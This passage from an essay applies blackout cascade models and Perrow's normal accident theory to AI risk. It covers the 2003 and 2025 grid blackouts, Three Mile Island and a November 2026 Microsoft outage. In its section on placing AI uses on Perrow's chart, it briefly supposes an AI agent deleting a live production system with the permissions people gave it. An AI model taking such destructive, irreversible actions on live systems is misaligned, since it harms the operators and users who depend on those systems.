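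This makes the five-premise argument about AI more exact. A tool that prevents initial faults lowers the whole frequency–severity curve, while anything that helps faults spread raises λ and mostly affects the large end. Suppose automation halves a system's initial faults but also removes enough time and spare capacity to raise λ from 0.8 to 0.95. Each year there would be half as many incidents, but twice as many total failures and about 14 times as many cascades of 100 or more failures. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a falling incident count is weak evidence about large accidents.

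In a second model from the same group, λ depends on load. The model has 1,000 identical components, each of which fails when its load passes 1. Their starting loads are spread evenly between some minimum and 1, and each failure adds 0.0004 to the load of every other component. When the average starting load is 0.6, each failure causes an average of 0.5 more, so λ is 0.5. Raising the average to 0.8 halves the range of starting loads, which puts twice as many components close to the limit and doubles λ to 1. Raising it to 0.9 halves the range again, and λ rises to 2.

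At an average load of 0.6, the number of failures has an exponential tail, and at 0.8 it has a power-law region. At 0.9, there is an 80% chance that all 1,000 components fail, a small chance of a few failures, and no chance of anything in between. Someone who thinks almost nothing lies between AI mishaps and catastrophe would expect a curve like this last one, with a separate bump at total failure. In this model, at least, whether accidents come in all sizes depends on the average load.

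Real grids are far more varied, and Dobson and colleagues say more work is needed to confirm that models this simple correspond to them. But λ is easier to estimate than the average size of a blackout. According to the 2016 paper by Carreras and colleagues, a large utility can estimate the average spread of line failures from one year of its own data, because the many small cascades carry information about it, while estimating the average blackout size takes decades.

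### Why a grid might settle near its critical load

The models explain why a grid close to its critical load would have blackouts of all sizes, but not why a real grid would operate near that load, when engineers could add spare capacity and managers could try to cut it. Dobson and colleagues take an answer from physics, self-organised criticality. The standard example is a sandpile to which someone keeps adding grains. The slope steepens until avalanches carry sand away as fast as it arrives, and after that avalanches of all sizes occur. In a 2004 paper, Carreras and colleagues compared blackouts with avalanches in a simulated sandpile and found that the size distributions matched closely.

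To test the idea on something more like a grid, the researchers built the OPA model, named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska. It simulates a network of power stations, lines and customers by repeating the following steps:

1. Demand everywhere grows by a small fixed percentage.
2. One or more lines fail at random.
3. The program works out the new flows and adjusts the power stations, cutting off customers only if it has to.
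4. Each line that became overloaded fails with a fixed probability. If any fail, the program goes back to step 3. When no more fail, the total load cut off is the size of the blackout.
5. After a blackout, the lines involved get slightly more capacity. Generating capacity also grows when its margin is low.

A strong grid has few blackouts and so gets few upgrades, while growing demand reduces its spare capacity. A weak grid gets many upgrades because it has many blackouts. In the simulations, the average line settles at about 70% of its capacity, and blackout sizes follow a power law consistent with the North American data. That loading results from the balance between growing demand and upgrades after blackouts, without anyone in the model aiming for it.

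Dobson and colleagues used the model to test what happens when operators get better at handling minor trouble. They added a rule that overloaded lines would not fail as long as fewer than ten were overloaded. Small cascades became rarer, but once the grid had settled into its new balance, large ones were more frequent than before. The researchers compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up until one fire becomes enormous.

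This bears on the reply that AI finds and repairs faults. If small failures persuade a company to pay for more capacity, a tool that quietly fixes them could leave the company less protected against a large one. The effect depends on demand continuing to grow and on upgrades following blackouts. Real engineers also respond, though less strongly, to near misses and simulated failures. A company that recorded the faults its AI caught and treated them as warnings could avoid much of the problem.

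### Other explanations for the heavy tail

In a rival theory, highly optimised tolerance, power laws result from good design. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed it for engineered systems, and Stubna and Fowler applied it to blackouts. In the model, engineers have a fixed budget for barriers that stop a failure from spreading. To minimise expected losses, they put most barriers where failures are likely to start and few where failures are rare. Common failures then stay small, while an unlikely one can spread far before it reaches a barrier. If blackouts spread along a line, the result is a power law with an α of exactly 1. The model fitted the North American data even better when Stubna and Fowler allowed for some misplaced barriers.

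In a self-organised grid, large blackouts happen because the grid runs near its limit, and the trigger hardly matters, whereas in an optimised grid they happen because the places likelier to fail were protected first and others were left exposed. A new technology might therefore be dangerous to an optimised grid even at moderate loads, because it could start failures in places where nobody had thought a barrier worthwhile.

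The timing of blackouts offers one way to choose between them. In a self-organised grid, the margins left by one blackout affect the next, so blackouts should show some memory. The Hurst exponent measures this. A value of 0.5 means no memory, and higher values mean that periods of heavy blackouts tend to persist. The first 15 years of North American data gave values close to 0.6. With 22 years, the 2016 paper found 0.60 to 0.62 for the eastern grid but only 0.46 to 0.53 for the western one. The longer record somewhat weakens the case for self-organisation, because if grids in general organise themselves, the western grid should show memory too.

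Hartmann and colleagues studied failures of individual generators and lines rather than whole blackouts. The timing of these failures was mostly random noise with some traits of self-organised criticality, while the lengths of the outages were more consistent with companies allocating repair crews and equipment as well as they could. Both mechanisms may be at work. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid*, however, concludes that the data make it difficult to accept that the European grid operates near a critical point at all.

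A heavy tail might not need a cascade. City sizes also follow a power law, and if a failure cuts off a whole city, a few huge cities are enough to produce a few huge blackouts. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) fits power laws to both cities and blackouts, and Hartmann and colleagues list city sizes among several explanations that remain open. Large storms are another source of large blackouts. The size distribution alone therefore can't establish that failures spread, and one has to look at individual blackouts to find out.

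### 14 August 2003

The largest blackout in North American history began in the Ohio territory of the utility FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) divides the blackout into a slow phase of almost four hours and a fast phase of about six minutes.

Conditions in northern Ohio began to deteriorate soon after midday. FirstEnergy's Eastlake power plant shut down unexpectedly early on, and at 14:14 the company's control-room computers started to fail. The failures included the alarm program, which, according to IT World Canada, gave operators visual and audible signals of events on their part of the grid. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the fault was in software with about four million lines of code. With the alarms silent, the screens looked normal, and EEPower's *DOE report says blackout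 was FirstEnergy's fault* reports that staff did not know the monitoring had stopped.

Between 15:05 and 15:57 three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines failed after touching trees that the company had not trimmed. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. At 15:39 the lower-voltage lines began to fail as well. People discussed the trouble by telephone throughout this period, but the operators still did not clearly understand the state of their own grid.

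At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line failed, cutting the high-voltage path from eastern to northern Ohio. Its current shifted at once to lines in neighbouring areas that could not sustain it. More Ohio lines failed three minutes later, then lines and power stations in Michigan. By 16:10:45 the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, and in the next minute or so it broke into several electrical islands, some of which kept their power.

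The blackout covered an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

In the branching model, the software fault that silenced the alarms removed a check on the spread of line failures without adding to the number of initial failures. Operators who had seen the first lines fail could have cut demand or rerouted power before the rest became overloaded. For almost two hours λ was rising, but people still had time to bring it down. After the Sammis–Star line failed, λ was well above 1 and events moved too fast for anyone to intervene.

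It is less clear how much blame the software deserves. In its interim findings, the task force said the software's failure "may have contributed significantly" to the blackout. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC objects to calling the alarm failure a cause, because it considers the real causes to be the decisions and omissions of the people and organisations responsible. But this is partly a dispute about the word "cause". FirstEnergy could have trimmed its trees and trained its staff better, and the afternoon would probably also have gone differently if the alarms had worked.

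Hines and colleagues expected large blackouts to become less frequent between 1984 and 2006 because so much information technology had entered grid control, but they found no decrease after adjusting for growing demand. It is also not obvious that the worst blackouts had become larger. The 2003 blackout affected 17% of the American population, compared with 15% for the 1965 blackout.

### 28 April 2025

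At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. The official investigation took almost a year. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the findings by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, sets out the sequence of events.

The problem was high voltage. Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. That morning the power flows between Spain and the rest of Europe had been oscillating, and the measures operators used to damp the oscillations also reduced the load on the lines, which pushed voltage up. Spain had equipment to absorb the excess reactive power, but operators had to switch it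 on by hand, and by 12:32 they had connected only about 58% of it.

Conventional power stations were supposed to help control the voltage but did so less than expected. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Power Magazine reports that around 500 MW of large renewable plants reduced output just after 12:32. They therefore absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose further.

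Then protective devices began to disconnect generators:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW lost near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW lost near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW lost across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others. Automatic systems cut off customers to rebalance supply and demand, as designed, but this could not stop a cascade of overvoltage. According to Digital Substation, roughly 2,000 MW of disconnections in 20 seconds grew into a loss of 31,500 MW, and full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

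ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the final report, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, with no single root cause, and attributes none of them to AI. The cascade fits the branching picture well, since each disconnection made the next more likely. It does not fit the picture of a grid running too close to the capacity of its lines, because light loading helped start the failures in Spain, whereas in OPA heavily loaded lines spread them. An engineer who had estimated λ from decades of overloaded lines would have had little warning, because no earlier blackout on the continental European grid had spread in this way.

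## Normal accident theory: complexity and tight coupling

Normal accident theory is about accidents that surprise designers and operators, as the Spanish blackout of 2025 did. If Perrow is right that the danger lies in a technology's structure, researchers can learn something about that danger before the technology has had any large accidents. This is why the theory appeals to people who study AI.

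### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives criteria for both dimensions. Interactions tend to be complex if parts sit close together, if several parts depend on one shared component, if there are feedback loops, if controls affect one another, or if operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one is complex, because trouble in either stage can appear in the other. The opposite of a complex system is a linear one, such as an assembly line, where a fault in the middle does not interact in surprising ways with a fault near the end.

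A system is tightly coupled if its steps cannot wait and must happen in a fixed order, only one method can reach the goal, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers must build in any buffers or substitutes beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can find additional ones when needed.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam: engineers can understand a failing section but cannot isolate it | Nuclear plant: small faults combine in unexpected ways and spread fast |
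| Loose coupling | Assembly line: the fault is easy to find and the work can wait | University: departments affect one another in unplanned ways, but a colleague can take an absent lecturer's class |

Perrow expects normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, but a system's place on his chart can change. He notes that the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine, and that rules that keep aircraft apart have loosened the coupling of air traffic control. New technology can therefore make a system simpler or more complex, so the premise that AI makes interactions harder to foresee needs its own evidence.

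### System accidents and component failures

Perrow also calls a normal accident a system accident. It happens when two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that no designer anticipated, and the result gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators. In a component failure accident, by contrast, something breaks and the consequences follow a predictable path, as when part of a dam gives way. Perrow calls system accidents normal because the possibility of them is built into the system, but he thinks they are rare and that component failure accidents are vastly more frequent.

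Perrow's *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) adds the demanding condition that everyone involved in a normal accident must have tried very hard to be safe. Fukushima does not meet this condition because the plant's owner admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Perrow also excludes Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, which he blames on avoidable mistakes or bad management. He treats the 2008 financial crisis similarly, since people had warned of it for years. In his view, complexity and coupling made such disasters worse but did not cause them.

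These exclusions matter when studying the largest accidents. Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by Perrow's figures, while Three Mile Island, his model example of a system accident, had no detectable effect on anyone's health. If most of the worst disasters start with negligence, the theory helps explain large accidents mainly through the idea of tight coupling, which lets a failure spread whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

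### Three Mile Island

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the compressed-air system that operated some of the valves. Without that water, the steam generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, so pressure in the reactor's cooling system began to rise. As designed, a relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the pumps stopped.

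The relief valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out. A light in the control room showed that the valve's electric power was off, which the operators took to mean that the valve had shut. Meanwhile, the emergency pumps for the steam generators had started, but no water could get through because someone had left two valves closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this.

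The instrument that misled operators most was working correctly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the plant had no gauge for the water level above the reactor core. Operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and assumed that if it held enough water, the core did too. But as the pressure fell, water around the core began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the reading rose while the reactor was losing water.

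The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill, so about five minutes into the accident they cut back the emergency cooling. By then around a hundred alarms had gone off. One operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away, because it gave him no useful information. The leak continued for two hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve. More than half of the core melted. The two million people living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

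Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. He argues that the staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

The case is very strong evidence for complexity, since the operators did what they had learned to do and made things worse. It is weaker evidence for tight coupling, at least in the sense of a lack of time. The automatic systems reacted within seconds, but the leak went on for more than two hours, and the operators could have ended it by closing one valve if they had understood what was happening.

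Three Mile Island is also a doubtful fit for Perrow's later definition. Perrow himself wrote that people at the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Water had leaked into the same valve controls at least twice before. The plant's procedures listed a drain-pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve. The reading reached 285°F, but the staff had grown used to high readings from a valve that leaked slightly. Perrow answers that even a careful company would have had such an accident eventually. That may be true, but a single accident at a careless company is not enough evidence for it.

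### Why trying harder might not be enough

Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems starts from a conflict between local and central control. In a complex system, the people closest to the equipment are the ones who can make sense of an odd combination of small faults, so they need the freedom to act on what they see. In a tightly coupled system, the response has to be immediate and the same everywhere, which leaves no time for local experiments. Control therefore has to be central, since only people at the top of the organisation can see the whole system. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control, and Perrow thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to provide them together. At Three Mile Island, the staff followed a rule that others had written in advance for a different situation, and somebody on the spot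 would have had to break it to save the core.

Each added safety device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Duplicate parts can also fail together. An airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same small seals off each of them. Backup parts can also lead people to take more risks. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because its joints had a second seal, which failed after the first.

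Designers could instead remove the complexity or the coupling, but both usually exist because they save money. Perrow mentions that Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. He concludes that society should redesign or shrink the systems that could cause a catastrophe, and abandon those, such as nuclear power, for which neither is enough.

### Organisations that seem to manage it

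The political scientist Todd La Porte, the organisational psychologist Karlene Roberts and others answered that some organisations do combine central and local control. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power-grid operators, which do dangerous work with few disasters, and called them high reliability organisations. Their leaders set common goals, drill people constantly and then trust them to act. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranked sailor can call off a landing.

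Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the American nuclear weapons system in a 1993 book. He found a long series of accidents and near misses, although the system looks highly reliable from outside because no weapon has ever detonated by accident. Perrow reports that training was often ineffective and that the organisations involved often failed to learn from accidents, or drew the wrong lessons, because each had its own interests to protect. Sagan judged that normal accident theory explained this record better.

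Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) reply in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that near misses can be read as luck or as proof that the defences held. This seems right. To choose between the readings, one would have to know how many safeguards remained each time and how likely each was to work, the kind of estimate an event tree requires.

Leveson and colleagues raise the more damaging objection that the systems in the high reliability examples are loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it matters. The sailor on the carrier can only decide to call off a landing, which is almost always safe because there is little other traffic. Calling off a landing may not be safe at a busy airport, where pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off on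 a crossing runway.

If so, carriers and air traffic control are good evidence that decoupling works, and they do not refute Perrow. But Perrow lists the air transport system, including traffic control, among complex and tightly coupled systems. Experts on both sides can't agree where such a well-studied system belongs, so the chart may not measure anything.

### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

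The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough. Leveson and colleagues make a similar complaint. They quote a footnote from Perrow's book in which he concedes that he may have judged how complex and coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. To the extent that he did, his chart cannot also explain why those accidents happened.

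Critics also argue that the theory's predictions fail. Airliners and nuclear weapons are complex and tightly coupled, which should make them dangerous, but they have good safety records. Mining is more loosely coupled and has always been deadly. Perrow's answer is that his theory predicts only system accidents, and miners mostly die in component failures. But this makes the theory hard to refute, because investigators of almost any disaster can find an avoidable mistake, which allows the disaster to be classed as a component failure.

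Perrow responds to criticism about measurement by citing a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker, which he says effectively measured complexity and coupling in the petrochemical industry and supported the theory. So measurement seems possible among similar plants, but putting a refinery and a stock exchange on the same scale would be much harder.

Leveson and colleagues recommend classifying each system by its own design rather than by its industry, because two reactors can differ greatly in coupling. This advice applies even more strongly to AI. The same model can sort post or run a power station, so AI as a category has no single position on the chart of complexity and coupling.

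### Reliability, safety and design

They also object that Perrow, like his high reliability opponents, assumes that accidents begin with something failing. They cite the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. As specified, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The legs and the software were both reliable, but the lander crashed because nobody had considered how the two would interact.

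This extends Perrow's theory, which centres on unforeseen interaction. But it undermines the usual method of counting initial failures and asking how they spread, because an AI-dependent system could have a large accident with no initial failure to count.

Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow gave up on design too early, because duplication was the only engineering remedy he considered. Engineers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or separate parts so that a failure doesn't spread. They can also prepare for accidents they haven't foreseen, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

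Perrow does recommend redesign, and in *Getting to Catastrophe* he praises modular systems because they stop failures from spreading. The two sides therefore differ mainly on how often a safer design can do the same job at an acceptable price. Dulac and colleagues say it usually can, though they concede that complex, tightly coupled designs are often more capable and efficient.

Leveson has since developed this into a general method, set out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), which treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers identify the states a system must never enter, then make sure that people, software and management keep it out of them. Leveson writes that most losses involving software come from faulty requirements, when a program does what its developers intended but the result is unsafe. Operators now mostly supervise automated controllers and can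 become confused about what state the system is in. Leveson expects AI to make this worse, but gives no data on how much. Her account of software also fits AI models imperfectly, because developers train them without specifying what they should do in every case.

### Earlier applications to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI systems are both complex and tightly coupled. When a model gives a wrong answer, its operator may not know whether the cause is a sensor, the training data or an attacker. In financial markets and on battlefields, a model may also act too quickly for a human supervisor to stop it. Maas points out that operators may not recognise a near miss, and so cannot learn from it. Automatic tripwires and monitors could help, but they add parts that can fail unnoticed.

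Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, agreed with Maas about complexity but considered the AI of the time loosely coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the system, since Maas included the markets and networks around a model, while Bianchi and colleagues looked mostly at the links between models. Their observation about those links is now out of date, because AI agents can pass their output to other programs, including other models, with no person in between.

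Bianchi and colleagues add two properties to Perrow's framework. AI is easily available, so many more people can build a risky system than could build a reactor. It is also incomplete, in that developers release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may do badly in unfamiliar conditions. Both properties increase the number of initial faults, which on its own would raise the frequency–severity curve without making it less steep.

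One proposed way to loosen coupling is a screen that asks the user to confirm an action before the AI carries it out. Such a screen is easy to add, but it works only if people read it. Maas describes American Patriot missile crews in 2003 who trusted the system so much that they approved attacks on friendly aircraft.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) scores coupling and complexity from 1 to 5. It acknowledges that the distinction between linear and complex is subjective, since a process that baffles a novice may look simple to an experienced operator. It also asks how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how well people can observe the system, how often someone checks it and how easily they could correct a fault. These questions are more useful than the scores, because two engineers who measure the delay in seconds or count the checks in a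 day should get the same answer.

### Three uses of AI on the chart

Suppose an insurer runs a program every night that sorts scanned letters into folders for clerks to read in the morning. This offline classifier is linear and loosely coupled, like an assembly line. A letter in the wrong folder stays there until a clerk moves it, and nothing else happens in the meantime. Maas makes an exception for cases like this, where people act on the output slowly enough to notice errors. Bianchi and colleagues might call the system complex because the model may be as opaque as any other, but opacity does less harm in a part that can affect the others in only one way. If the insurer let the program reject claims automatically, the system would become more tightly coupled.

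An AI agent that can change settings and delete data on a company's live servers is part of a complex and tightly coupled system. The system is complex because many services share those servers, other automatic tools react to whatever the agent does, and the agent has to infer the system's state from logs. It is tightly coupled because the agent's commands take effect in seconds, some are irreversible, and stopping halfway through a change may leave the servers in a worse state than finishing it would.

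How tight the coupling is depends on the company's decisions. An article on AIhub argues that when an AI deletes a live system, it uses permissions that people defined. Requiring approval for deletions and keeping tested backups would loosen the coupling considerably, though the interactions would remain complex.

Trading agents that interact in one market are the most extreme example here of complexity combined with tight coupling. Every order can move the price, and the other agents respond to the new price, so the market is one large feedback loop. Firms keep their strategies secret, so no operator can see the whole system. Williams and Yampolskiy use automated trading as their example of tight coupling, because a market can go from apparent normality to catastrophe before anyone notices a problem. An exchange can halt trading, but only because someone designed that buffer in advance,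 as is typical of tightly coupled systems. No single firm can fix the market's design, because the interactions are between firms.

### What the chart cannot tell us

These placements don't include accident frequencies. An inevitable accident might happen every ten years or every 100,000. Williams and Yampolskiy quote a reply by Shrivastava and colleagues that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the wait for an accident is much longer than the system's working life. A system with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster each year has a 0.4% chance of one over 40 years.

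The chart also doesn't show how bad an accident would be. A university is complex and a bread factory can be tightly coupled, but neither is likely to kill thousands of people. Even a chemical plant would do so only if several unlucky conditions coincided, such as a large leak, wind blowing toward a crowded town, and no warning. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases over 20 years that could have been as deadly but weren't, because the other conditions were missing.

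The size of an accident also depends on how tightly a system is coupled to other systems. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together and bring down other systems. Some did fail, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He also credited the enormous repair effort beforehand, so the episode is only modest evidence that a failure in one system won't spread to others.

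For AI, the theory's most serious gap is that it has no rule for how much a given use changes a system's complexity or coupling. Tight coupling should raise λ, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, but Perrow's criteria do not establish whether the rise is slight or enough to make large cascades many times as frequent.

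## Outages of shared computing services

Perrow's chart does not show how far a failure spreads, but a well-documented accident can. On 12 November 2026, Exchange Online, the email service that many companies and governments rent from Microsoft, failed worldwide. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, puts the number of people without email at 450 million. Reuters' *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) reports that the outage hit governments from Australia to the United States, delayed trading firms and disrupted airline communications.

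### How the Microsoft 365 outage unfolded

The fault dated from July, when Microsoft updated the gateway servers through which users' connections reach Exchange Online. According to Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, the defect was in a Windows configuration that Exchange Online used, not in the standard version. Under heavy load, it made processor cores compete for a lock, which lets only one core at a time work on a shared piece of data. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that this competition gets worse on machines with more cores, and that Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores. The update passed those tests and ran for more than three months without trouble.

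By 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Microsoft first attributed this to an unrelated problem from the previous day, but its final report attributed it to planned maintenance. About fifteen hours before the collapse, Microsoft had also moved traffic for Teams, its chat and meeting service, from another gateway to the one Exchange used. Traffic then rose to its usual peak during the North American working day. Microsoft says this combination was within normal operating limits and would not have disrupted service without the defect.

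Whenever a server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to healthy servers, which made them more likely to fail in the same way. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) tracks the collapse from outside the system, using traffic data from many broadband providers. The table combines Infoblox's times with those in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report.

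| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 16:20 | First effects on users, according to Microsoft |
| 17:33–17:34 | Exchange traffic collapses in Santiago and Chicago |
| 17:49 | Half of the 32 locations that will go dark have lost more than half their traffic |
| 17:52 | London, Brazil and India have fallen |
| About 18:35 | Total Exchange traffic is down 84% |
| 13 November, about 11:20 | Traffic begins to recover |
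| 16:10 | Effects on users end |

Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft had partitioned its network to keep trouble within one region, but the trouble spread to others.

Such a cascade speeds up. If servers share a fixed amount of traffic equally, losing 14% of them raises the load on each of the others by 16%, losing half doubles it, and losing 80% multiplies it by five. The next failure adds 1% to the load on each remaining server when 100 are running, and 5% when 20 are running. In the blackout model with 1,000 identical components, every failure added the same small load to the others. Here each failure adds more than the one before, so λ tends to rise during the cascade.

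Users' devices then kept the servers down. Phones and copies of Outlook that got no answer tried again, and connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above normal while responses fell to about 73% below normal. This backlog overloaded servers as they restarted, and they failed again immediately. Infoblox calls this a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after the original fault is gone.

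The July change was months old, so Microsoft couldn't quickly undo it with its usual tools. Its engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier behaviour, and they applied it to large blocks of servers at a time, such as half a region or more. Updating many servers together makes sense in a metastable failure, because a server that returns alone receives all the waiting traffic.

The size of the accident depends on how it is measured. Redmond reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) that his own email came back after nearly 18 hours, while Microsoft's official duration is 23 hours and 50 minutes. A headline carried in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) puts insured losses at $100 million to $700 million, so an accident's severity can be uncertain by a factor of seven even after it has happened.

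*Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published the company's account of the causes, said the outage amounted to "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". In a heavy-tailed system, a single outage like this can outweigh years of small faults.

### Which of Perrow's criteria it meets

The outage meets most of the criteria for interactive complexity. Several services depended on one gateway. Traffic shifted away from failing servers and caused more servers to fail, creating a feedback loop. Controls also affected one another, because the switch that kept Teams running put extra load on Exchange. Operators had trouble determining the state of the system, and Landymore describes an internal memo that compared their situation to a "fog of war". They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 group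 chats because the diagnostic data they needed was scattered across different tracking systems.

The evidence on coupling is unusually good because Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could move from the faulty gateway to other paths, while Exchange Online could not. In Infoblox's data, the services that moved kept their normal daily traffic while Exchange traffic collapsed. Microsoft still lists the services that moved as affected, and some of a service's functions can fail while its traffic stays high. But the contrast in traffic is large, and it is what Perrow would expect from a difference in coupling.

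Lack of time played a less obvious part in the outage. The cascade went round the world in about 20 minutes, too fast for people to work out what was happening. But Teams had moved its traffic fifteen hours earlier, and operators could have moved some of it back before the cascade if they had known about the defect. As at Three Mile Island, they had time to act early on but did not understand the problem.

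This outage looks like a normal accident on Perrow's original definition. Conditions that were harmless separately combined in a way nobody foresaw, got past the safeguards and confused the operators. It is doubtful that the outage meets his later definition, which requires that everyone tried very hard to be safe, because the company made the fairly basic mistake of testing software on weaker machines than the ones that would run it. One could also call the outage a common-cause failure, because every gateway server with the July update had the same defect. An analyst who assumed the servers would fail independently would have put the chance of losing 80% of them at practically zero.

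The outage is also evidence about whether accidents come in all sizes. A service whose overload can sustain itself tends to be either working or almost entirely down, with few stable states in between. Its frequency–severity curve might then have a bump at near-total failure instead of a smooth tail. A single outage can't settle this, but it suggests that fitting a straight line to Microsoft's small outages could lead someone to misjudge how often large ones happen.

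### The other outages that week

On the afternoon of 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that instability spread to 17 of the agency's 22 en route traffic centres. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had destabilised ageing equipment. The network stabilised once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked two sites, in Texas and Arkansas. Airlines cancelled 12,462 flights, though the FAA cautions that the stop did not directly cause all of them.

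The cause is still in dispute. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fibre made it worse. The router's maker says its device worked as the installer had configured it. The FAA said on 15 November that the root cause was under investigation.

Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, lists four more failures between 13 and 17 November, and Deutscher adds one at the National Security Agency:

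| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Workday, a business software company | Service to more than 10,000 companies | An unintended connection between its disaster recovery environment and its live databases |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Data that pilots need before departure, for 30 minutes | A technology problem |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Logins and transfers, for much of the day | A software bug |
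| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay, the App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | A classified internal network | Not specified |

Workday's case is a small example of Perrow's warning about safety devices, since the company's disaster-recovery equipment became part of the outage. Kerravala concludes that none of the six outages on his list was caused by a cyberattack and that, as far as anyone can tell, they were unrelated.

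Walker gives mixed evidence on whether this run of failures was part of a trend. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, received nearly 6 million problem reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But the previous 30 days had three major outages, compared with a typical five. Downdetector must set a high threshold for "major", because Kerravala counts six outages in six days.

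A record week and a below-average month would be expected if accidents became fewer but larger, but they can also occur together by chance. If major outages happen independently at an average of five a month, about one month in four will have three or fewer, and every year has a record week. The number of complaints also depends on how many people notice a failure, so an outage of email and a bank can produce a record even if services fail as often as before.

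### What part AI had

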